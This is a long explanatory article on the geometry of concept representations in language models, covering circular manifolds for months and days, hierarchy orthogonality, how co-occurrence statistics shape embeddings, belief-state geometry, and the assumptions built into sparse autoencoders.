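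The bend isn't something the task requires. A transformer gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives the number n a probability proportional to

exp((μ/σ²)n − (1/2σ²)n²).

If the stored vector for each number n had the entries n and n² along two directions, those directions would be enough to represent a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, leaving out the final rescaling step. Their strengths would be μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). With σ = 100, the first strength would be 0.03 for a mean of 300 and 0.07 for a mean of 700. The halfway value, 0.05, gives a mean of exactly 500 and leaves the spread unchanged, so straight-line steering would work perfectly. Llama has learned a different layout, and the bend is evidence about that layout.

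The experiment covers only numbers, and the steering took place at the last layer, just before the output. Work on days and months shows why the layer matters. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around the ring of days and found that its answers passed smoothly through the days in between. When they steered in a straight line, the answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours. For months, distances along the ring correlated at 0.89 with distances between the model's sets of answer probabilities, compared with 0.53 for straight-line distances. But they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where changing the vector affects the probabilities fairly directly. When Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2, the output changed in steps from one day to the next.

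Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a vector between two days could represent uncertainty about which one is right. They used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". As the odds became more even, the vectors moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it from one day to the other. At even odds they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre. Each day thus has something like its own spoke, and a vector's position along the spoke reflects how likely that day is, given the sentence.

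A spoke with a varying length is very close to a direction with a varying strength. The days may therefore be seven directions in superposition, packed into a plane like the three at 120 degrees and arranged in calendar order. The packing does little harm because a sentence usually refers to one day at a time. If this is right, the days form a ring, but each is stored as a direction. This wouldn't explain the curve for means, where the values between any two points are also possible beliefs.

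### A sum of shapes

A wider formula covers all these cases:

h = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n

Each p is a point on its own manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved shape. For a French text about August, one term would be August's point on the circle of months and another a point on the line for "French". When a manifold is a straight line through the origin, its term is za, as in the original formula, so directions are a special case. Engels and colleagues write each term as Vf, where f is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates on a circle, and V is a table of weights that maps those numbers into activation space.

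The wider formula is still a sum, and it still assumes that few concepts are active at once and that different concepts occupy nearly orthogonal parts of the space. It drops only the assumption that every concept can be reduced to independent strengths. Each shape has its own structural assumptions. A line suits a concept that varies in amount, and a circle suits a sequence that returns to its start.

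Any circle lies in a plane, so the original formula can always describe it with two directions. Engels and colleagues present their formula as a stricter version of the original, because it also specifies which directions belong together. Whether a network has "a circle" or "two directions" therefore depends on whether the rest of the network uses the two directions as a unit, which a plot can't show.

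The wider formula could also be made to fit any network, which is a weakness. Sarfati and colleagues found that they couldn't reconstruct the vectors for all combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding points from their two curves. The formula still holds if one counts the two quantities as a single, two-dimensional manifold. But if that is allowed whenever addition fails, one could treat the whole of activation space as one manifold. The formula is informative only if the manifolds are small and numerous.

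Both formulas also give each concept the same shape in every context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind treat concepts as static objects. A fixed shape is roughly right for the days of the week, because different contexts moved the whole ring but hardly changed the arrangement of the days on it.

### A hierarchy at right angles

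Classical systems such as INTERNIST relied on hierarchies, and some researchers think language models encode hierarchies geometrically. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Choe, Veitch and colleagues, 2025) extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", by giving each a vector with a definite length. A set of categories then forms a polytope, a shape with flat sides and one corner per category, such as a triangle for mammal, bird and fish.

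They also proved that, under their definitions, a category is at right angles to the step from it to any of its subcategories:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

For example, let animal be (1, 0), mammal (1, 1) and bird (1, −1). The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1), which is at right angles to (1, 0). Moving from bird to mammal changes only the second number, so the result is just as much an animal. If models work this way, the format itself encodes "every mammal is an animal", and a model would get that inference without extra work. Choe and colleagues reported that the predicted geometry appears in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 families of language models. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces this geometry to which words appear together.

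However, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same geometry where it shouldn't appear. When they ran the original code on words for emotions instead of animals, joy came out at right angles to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also got the same right angles and polytopes from five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and from a model's output vectors before training, when the numbers were still random.

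They blame a step called whitening, which comes before the measurement. It stretches and squeezes the space until the vectors for the whole vocabulary spread equally in every direction, and this pushes most pairs of vectors towards right angles. Suppose a vocabulary has only six tokens, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors exactly orthogonal, with length one. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a by itself a "lant". If the vector for blegg is the average of its three members, then

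ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3

so ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0, just as for animals and mammals. (Golechha and colleagues use the sum of the three members, which would give −2, but their point holds for the average.) The words are meaningless and the model has learned nothing about them.

A real vocabulary has far more tokens than the model has dimensions, so whitening can't make every pair exactly orthogonal. But random unit vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with typical dot products of only about 1/√2048 = 0.02. Polytopes also arise easily by chance, since any four random points in a space that large will form the corners of a tetrahedron.

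The objection doesn't refute the theorem, and models may well encode hierarchies. But it removes most of the evidence from right angles and polytopes, because a model with no information about animals would pass the same test. Convincing evidence would have to be something random vectors don't produce. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that three related human languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for their family. We would expect this from almost any vectors after whitening. But the distances within these shapes also reflect how similar the languages are, whereas random vectors would all be about equally far apart. The distances are therefore better evidence than the shapes that the model has learned something about how languages are related.

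## How does training data give representations their shape?

The ring of months in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama must reflect something the models learned, because random vectors would not put the months in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the ring to how often words appear near each other in text. Its proof concerns word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. These models have no attention or deep stack of layers, so a ring can form without either.

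### From word counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 words of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. From these counts, they calculated P_ij, the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i, the overall frequency of word i.

Frequent words turn up near everything, so the next step compares each count with chance. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

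M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is 0 if the pair occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 0.4 if it occurs together 1.5 times as often as that. All entries lie between −2 and 2.

Training then adjusts the word vectors to bring the dot product of any two as close as possible to their entry in M. This closely approximates how word2vec, a well-known program of this kind, works. Matching every entry exactly for 25,000 words could take as many as 25,000 numbers per word. Embeddings usually have far fewer, so training minimizes the overall error instead.

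That compromise depends on the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector v is a list, with one number per word, that M merely rescales:

Mv = λv

The factor λ is the eigenvector's eigenvalue. The best embedding with d numbers per word uses the d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Word i gets the coordinates √|λ₁| v₁(i), √|λ₂| v₂(i) and so on, with each v scaled to length one. Anyone with the counts can therefore calculate the word vectors without training a model.

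### Four seasons and twelve months

Suppose the only words are the four seasons, with these entries in M:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Summer | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Neighbouring seasons occur together about 22 per cent more often than chance, and opposite ones a third less often. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 for winter, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for spring, −1.4 for summer and 0 for autumn. The result is the same list times 1.4, so this is an eigenvector. There are four in all:

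| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1.4 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.4 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 |

The first eigenvector gives every season the same coordinate, so principal component analysis removes it by subtracting the average. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1.4 then become the top two components. After rescaling, they put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), the corners of a square in calendar order. The last eigenvector adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the square into a shallow saddle.

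The lists (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine and a sine wave, sampled every 90 degrees. Waves appear because each entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are, a property that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Take a wave that advances by an angle α from one month to the next and has the value cos θ at some month. The months d steps before and d steps after it have the same entry, C(d), so together they contribute

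C(d) [cos(θ − dα) + cos(θ + dα)] = 2C(d) cos(dα) cos θ.

This is the same multiple of cos θ for every starting month. Summing over all distances gives another fixed multiple of cos θ, as the definition of an eigenvector requires.

The counts determine only the size of each wave. In Wikipedia, the entries for pairs of months shrink roughly exponentially as the months get further apart, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. The two once-a-year waves put the months on a circle, and the twice-a-year waves bend the circle into a saddle, which some researchers call a "Pringle".

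Historical years don't return to their start, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The first component runs from one end of the period to the other and the second rises and falls, so plotting them together gives an open loop. Faster waves add ripples to it. If the vectors match M, the squared distance between two years d apart is 2C(0) − 2C(d). If C(d) = exp(−d/30), for example, the squared distance is 0.57 for a gap of 10 years, 1.93 for 100 and 2.00 for 200. The years therefore can't lie on a straight line, where doubling the gap would quadruple the squared distance. For the distance to level off like this, the curve has to keep turning into new dimensions.

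A linear probe can still read the date from such a curve, because waves of different speeds can add up to something close to a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that the probe's error shrinks as it is given more of the waves. Finding a direction for dates with a probe is therefore not evidence that the dates lie along a line.

The predicted shapes appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, when it processed prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For the 48 contiguous American states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance on the map. This assumption predicts leading patterns that change slowly across the country, and both kinds of model had them. The theory predicted the waves' speeds and relative sizes well, but usually not their absolute sizes.

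### Erasing the counts between months

Karkada and colleagues found that embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still place the months on a circle, in the right order, after the entries for pairs of months are erased. They set each of these entries to 0, the value it would have if the two months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but the experiment left the text unchanged. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The dot products between months were also close to the erased entries.

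Other words preserve the information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose the matrix for the four seasons also includes the words "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", one for each season. Their entries with the seasons and with each other follow the same pattern as before, but all 16 entries among the seasons are set to 0. The largest eigenvalue is now 2.27, which again occurs twice, and its eigenvectors put the seasons at (0.56, 0), (0, 0.56), (−0.56, 0) and (0, −0.56), the same square at two thirds of its former size. Winter and summer have a dot product of −0.31, although their matrix entry is 0. The eigenvectors that would cancel this discrepancy have eigenvalues of only −0.87, so an embedding with few dimensions leaves them out.

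Compression produces a default inference. When the co-occurrence counts between seasons are uninformative, a small embedding places the seasons based on the other words they appear with. An embedding with enough dimensions could reproduce the zero counts instead.

In Wikipedia text, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect is much stronger with a full vocabulary, because the eigenvalues for the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words, while the erased block of month pairs has only 12 × 12 = 144 entries. Because the experiment used word embeddings, it doesn't show that a language model trained on text without sentences that mention months together would also learn the circle, but it makes this likely.

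### Chords and stars

The months form a circle because moving all of them forward by the same number of steps leaves the word statistics nearly unchanged. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) proves a corresponding result for many other symmetries. A set of such rearrangements is called a group if it contains all their combinations and reversals. Every group has basic patterns, called irreducible representations, which play the role that sine and cosine waves play for the months. (This technical sense of "representation" is unrelated to surrogates.) When word statistics have a group's symmetry, these patterns supply the embedding's coordinates, and the text determines how large each pattern is.

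Music is a good test because musicians already know its symmetries. Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. They then averaged the counts over all transpositions and over inversion, which exchanges major and minor. This reduced the 300 independent counts to 19 values, which still accounted for 82 per cent of the variation.

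The symmetry allows several circles of chords, including one on which neighbours are a semitone apart, as on a keyboard. Bach's habits make a different circle dominate, on which moving a chord by a semitone turns it by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050 degrees, 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart, such as C and G, are therefore next to each other, forming the circle of fifths that music students learn. The predicted positions matched the actual embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98.

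Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the basic patterns are waves on a sphere, called spherical harmonics. The three simplest are the sphere's coordinates, but the theory also predicts finer patterns. Storan and colleagues later found these finer patterns, in the expected order, in five of the seven models.

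This is weaker evidence than the result for Bach. Storan and colleagues didn't have the models' training text, so they used the dot products between activation vectors in place of M. They showed that similarity inside the models depends largely on angle and that the harmonics follow from this, but not that word counts produced the similarity. They acknowledge that their theorems cover word embeddings and that applying them to a language model's activations depends on an empirical assumption.

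### Shapes that form within a prompt

The most obvious difference between language models and word embeddings is that language models use context. A word embedding has a single vector for both the month "May" and the verb, so the vector lies off the circle formed by the other months. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its vector moves closer to the circle from layer to layer. The co-occurrence theory doesn't explain how context moves the vector.

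A prompt can create a shape that the training data didn't supply. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They walked at random from neighbour to neighbour and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. Once the list was long enough, a plot of the first two principal components at layer 26 showed the grid. When they put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the calendar-order ring from training stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

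Park and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖²

The energy, which is lower when neighbouring words on the grid have closer vectors, fell as the list grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting a valid next word. The researchers proved that if vectors minimise this energy without all collapsing to one point, a plot of their principal components reproduces the grid. They suggest that the model performs a similar minimisation internally, but the cause may be simpler. Neighbours on the grid are also neighbours in the list, so mixing each word's vector with those of the words just before it would lower the energy. Karkada and colleagues propose that the model computes co-occurrence statistics within the prompt, which would make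 the grid another case of their theory.

Models make little use of the grid, whatever produces it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the grids in four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. The models could continue a walk directly, but they often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply. The vectors reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

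A second task required the models to use the grid more explicitly. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new case. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates instead, some exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Frontier reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, also had only limited success. Lepori and colleagues call representations that a model holds but doesn't use "inert". Most of these grids would fail the standard for surrogates.

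### Beliefs about a hidden state

Co-occurrence counts concern pairs of words, but a language model predicts the next token from everything before it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of. They assumed that the tokens come from a process with hidden states. The predictor has access only to the tokens, so it can at best assign a probability to each state, and these probabilities make up its belief.

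One of their examples repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The belief consists of the probabilities that the next token is the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random bit, and it starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If a 1 arrives, it can't have been the fixed 0, and it is twice as likely to have been the fixed 1 as the random bit. The cycle then moves on one step, so the belief about the next token becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a 0 comes next, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

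At the start of a sequence and after "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But one more token is enough to locate the process in its cycle only after "10". A predictor that treated the two situations alike could still predict the next token well, but it would predict later ones worse. Training on next-token prediction therefore rewards a network for representing more than the next token's probabilities.

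The general rule for updating a belief η when token x arrives is

η′ = ηT_x / (sum of the entries of ηT_x)

where T_x holds the probabilities of producing x while moving from each state to each other state. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on its output and fitted a linear map from activation vectors of 64 numbers to beliefs. The fractal appeared. When they shuffled which belief went with which vector, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the fitting procedure hadn't drawn the fractal by itself.

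The co-occurrence theory fails for another process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Any two of these bits are independent, so pair counts contain no structure and the theory predicts no shape. The transformer nevertheless separated the 36 possible beliefs. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between its representations, while differences in the next token's probabilities accounted for only 31 per cent. This arrangement was present in the layers combined but not in any single layer.

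Deep networks can thus learn structure that pairs of words don't reveal. This doesn't refute the account of the months. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn simple correlations first, and they suppose that more complex computations build on these correlations.

The network's design may also affect the shape of its representations. Exact belief updating multiplies one matrix per token in order, while attention adds up contributions from earlier positions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the shapes to a restricted form of belief updating that attention can carry out.

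Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks use the beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two simple automata that respond to each other's outputs. The full belief about such a pair is a tensor product, like Smolensky's representation of a sentence. It needs 26 dimensions when each automaton has three states and one automaton has three possible actions to keep track of. Storing a separate belief about each automaton takes only 10, and the transformers did this. When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with one from a different sequence, the transformers' predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied. Predictions for some other processes were harder to steer.

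The network's separate beliefs show that describing the data as two agents responding to each other saves space. They don't show that the world contains two agents, because Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of tokens can be described this way. Similarly, the tokens don't determine a unique set of hidden states, since infinitely many sets can produce the same tokens. The beliefs that Shai and colleagues found concern the smallest such set, which omits any difference that never affects the text.

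All of these networks were small and learned artificial data. There is little evidence from large language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched pretrained models for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, but notes that directions covering different parts of one variable can produce the same shape. Only one candidate passed both prediction and intervention tests.

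### The world, or text about it

The calendar shapes the ring of months only through what people write. Wikipedia's curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because editors wrote so many articles that discuss them. Some structure comes from how the model splits text into tokens, rather than from the world or the writers. Gemma 2 2B splits a year into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar vectors. Its representations of American states differ most between one-token names and two-token names, such as "New York".

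The night sky is an example of how much the kind of text matters. Storan and colleagues looked for the sphere in 24 astronomy books by testing whether co-occurrence followed position in the sky, and picked the four star-observing guides that passed, which total 131,000 tokens. A general sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as large had no trace of the sphere, mainly because Wikipedia uses the same names in other senses. The success of the four guides is partly a result of this selection, but with 24 books and a 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would be expected to supply only about one.

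A stargazing guide groups stars by where an observer should look, so two stars that are close together in the guide, and therefore in the embedding, may be hundreds of light years apart. The sphere represents directions from Earth accurately but omits distance. The model inherits this ontological commitment from people who wrote for stargazers.

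## What do interpretability tools assume about what they find?

The researchers who found the ring of months and the sphere of stars chose those concepts in advance, collected activation vectors for words related to them, and examined how the vectors were arranged. A language model probably also represents many concepts that nobody would think to look for. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Engels and colleagues used to search GPT-2. Although an SAE learns its dictionary of vectors without labels, its design restricts which concepts it can find and in what form.

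### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a code z, which is a long list of strengths:

z = g(Wh + b)

Each row of W acts as a template, as in an ordinary layer, and g is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the vector from the code:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + c

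Each d is a dictionary entry, a vector with as many numbers as h, and c is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights, entries and offsets to make this loss small over millions of activation vectors:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The entries have a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the entries longer and the strengths smaller. Some designs replace the second term with a limit on the number of active entries. For example, one of the SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) has 32,768 entries for Llama-3.1-8B's vectors of 4,096 numbers, and uses at most 64 at a time.

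To interpret an entry, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common.

The decoder in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses the sum of directions from the linear representation hypothesis, but doesn't allow negative strengths. An SAE therefore describes every vector as a sum of directions, whether or not the network uses the vector that way.

### Which regions an encoder can pick out

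SAE designs differ mainly in the function g. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common choices work by projection, which means replacing the list of scores Wh + b with the nearest list in some fixed set. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which projects onto the set of lists without negative numbers. It turns (0.7, −0.3, 0.2) into (0.7, 0, 0.2). TopK projects onto the lists that have no negative numbers and at most k nonzero ones, so with k = 1 it gives (0.7, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection, setting every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

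A sparse autoencoder's activation function determines where in activation space each encoder unit is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept's vectors from all others (linear separability). A TopK unit is active only when its score is among the k highest, so its region also depends on the other units. Hindupur and colleagues describe that region as a set of high-dimensional pyramids, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same k for every input, so it suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

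A concept can fail the first condition even if it lies along a single direction. Suppose a network places cold, mild and hot weather at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A threshold at 2.5 isolates hot, but no single threshold isolates mild, because it lies between cold and hot.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored units by F1, which is 1 when a unit is active for all of a concept's examples and nothing else. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In a second test, in 128 dimensions, five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 per cent of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions.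 The other designs used more entries for clusters with more dimensions.

They also built an alternative called SpaDE, which gives each unit a prototype, a point p in activation space, and computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖h − p₁‖², …, −λ‖h − p_m‖²)

where λ is now a scaling factor and sparsemax projects onto the lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. If λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). The nearest prototype gets the most weight and the distant one gets none. A unit is thus active only near its prototype, and the number of active units can vary.

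SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. Hindupur and colleagues designed it to handle the two properties that their artificial data had, so its success there is unsurprising. Their tests on real activations are better evidence. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar of English, SpaDE's best units matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the image model DINOv2, SpaDE had the best-matching units for all ten image classes, with perfect scores for a few, such as French horns and petrol pumps.

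But when Bhalla and colleagues trained SpaDE on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained only about 62 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors, compared with at least 84 per cent for the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs. Bhalla and colleagues also proved that prototypes are a poor fit for vectors that combine several concepts. A prototype near the vector for a French text about August contains the contributions of both concepts, so it can't also be near the vector for August alone. Covering every combination of 12 months and 10 languages would take 120 prototypes, but only 22 directions. Hindupur and colleagues had concentrated on concepts that exclude each other, where this problem doesn't arise.

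In "Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry", Hindupur and colleagues compare their argument to Locatello and colleagues' theorem that the true factors behind unlabelled data can't be identified without further assumptions. They don't claim that SpaDE, the sparse autoencoder they introduce, is the best design, and they expect that no single sparse autoencoder will suit every network.

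The restriction comes partly from interpreting units one at a time. No single unit can isolate mild weather, but if one unit is active above 1.5 and another is active below 2.5, both are active at once only when the weather is mild. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when such combinations succeed in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Roughly, ReLU units can together isolate a concept if no other vector lies inside the convex hull of the concept's vectors, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. In one of their tests, on a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU unit scored 0.41 and seven units together scored 0.89.

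The encoder can also produce a hierarchy that isn't in the data. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters with no parent-child relations. For each cluster, they found the region where all the units that respond to it are active together. The region for a cluster near the middle contained 92 to 95 per cent of the next cluster outwards, but the outer cluster's region contained only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner cluster. This is probably because a region behind a flat boundary has no outer edge, so it includes whatever lies further out. An analyst might wrongly conclude from this pattern that one concept is a kind of the other, as in INTERNIST's hierarchy of diseases.

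### A circle in a dictionary

The number of entries that an SAE may use at once also affects what it finds. Suppose a dictionary has four entries in the plane of the months, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). January, at (0.87, 0.5), is 0.87 times the first entry plus 0.5 times the third. August, at (−0.5, −0.87), is 0.5 times the second plus 0.87 times the fourth. Each axis needs two entries because strengths can't be negative, but no month uses more than two entries at once. A ReLU encoder with the same four vectors as its templates computes these strengths exactly for every point on the circle.

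The first entry is active from October to February and strongest in December, so someone who read the texts that activate it might label it "winter". The other three would look like spring, summer and autumn, and none of the four stands for a month. The four strengths together specify every point on the circle, but a reader couldn't tell that from a list of four seasons.

Now suppose only one entry may be active. The best code for January is 0.87 times (1, 0), which is also the best code for November, at (0.87, −0.5), so the SAE's output is the same for both months. A dictionary with one entry for each month solves this, but it turns the circle into a one-hot code. The order of the months is then recorded only in the angles between the dictionary entries, and a point halfway between January and February has to be coded as one or the other. The network's vectors are the same in both cases,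 but an analyst who reads the labels would find four overlapping seasons in one and twelve separate months in the other.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues name these outcomes. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of entries can reconstruct all of it, with one entry for each dimension it spans, so two for a circle. Two are enough if the offset c shifts the circle to where both strengths are positive. With c = (−1, −1), for instance, January is c plus 1.87 times (1, 0) plus 1.5 times (0, 1). An SAE tiles a manifold if different entries cover different parts. They call the tiling shattering when the parts hardly overlap, as with one entry per month, and dilution when many redundant entries overlap, as when a circle has 50 entries and several are active for every month.

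Their theorem gives conditions for capture. The manifold has to lie in a flat k-dimensional space spanned by k of the dictionary's entries, and the cosine between any two entries in the whole dictionary has to stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold well, those k entries can reconstruct it almost as well by themselves. A dictionary with one entry per month breaks the cosine condition, because neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87.

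The theorem assumes that training has put the right entries in the dictionary. It also applies to an idealised procedure that searches the dictionary for a good code, whereas a real encoder produces the code in one step.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data where they knew the right answer. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 entries and various limits on how many could be active. Capture was best with a limit of about four and got worse as the limit rose or fell. That limit is surprisingly low, since four of these manifolds together occupy about ten dimensions on average. By another of their measures, the best limits were between 8 and 16, so the experiment gives no simple rule for choosing one.

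Bhalla and colleagues examined how SAEs capture Llama-3.1-8B's manifolds for quantities such as temperature, age, colour and historical years. The SAEs needed far more entries than a manifold has dimensions, and adding more eventually brought little improvement. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. For historical years, some entries were active once every ten years, and others indicated the decade. The SAE may not be the only cause of this pattern. The same model represents numbers on several circles, one with a period of 10, so an entry that responds every ten years could reflect the network's own structure.

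### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has split a manifold, its dictionary doesn't show which entries belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped entries that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which entries are active at the same time. They record each entry as +1 if it is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

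p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ b_i s_i)

The numbers b account for how often each entry is active. A positive J_ij means that entries i and j tend to be active together after taking all the other entries into account, and a negative J_ij means that they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, captured manifolds should give positive values of J_ij, shattered ones negative values, and diluted ones a mixture. The method puts two entries in the same group if J_ij is strongly positive or strongly negative.

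On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. The researchers also compared it with four simpler measures in a small test of nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simple measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while similarity of direction failed to separate them. The researchers call their method a workaround.

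The method can also group concepts that don't form a continuous shape. French, German and Spanish exclude each other in most texts, just as August and September do, so their entries would also have strongly negative values of J. Bhalla and colleagues check whether each group has a low-dimensional structure, but separate points can also lie in a plane, as the days of the week seem to.

### Does geometry explain the failures of SAEs?

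Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same data often learn different dictionaries, and changing the strength of a single dictionary entry often doesn't steer a model reliably. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved manifolds in the model's representations account for both problems.

The explanation works well for the months. One SAE might divide the circle into twelve parts and another into ten, and both would reconstruct it well with different entries. Steering goes wrong because entries don't replace each other. Adding the entry for August to the vector for December gives

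(1, 0) + (−0.5, −0.87) = (0.5, −0.87)

which is October. Adding it twice gives (0, −1.73), in the direction of September but well outside the circle.

The evidence supports less than the example suggests. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that the dictionaries differed but the codes for points on a given manifold agreed closely. This suggests that SAEs can preserve the same geometry with different dictionary entries, but it doesn't explain why two runs of the same design disagree. They also didn't test whether curvature is what makes single entries unreliable for steering. Their steering experiments instead moved vectors between the average positions for different values, such as Wednesday and Thursday.

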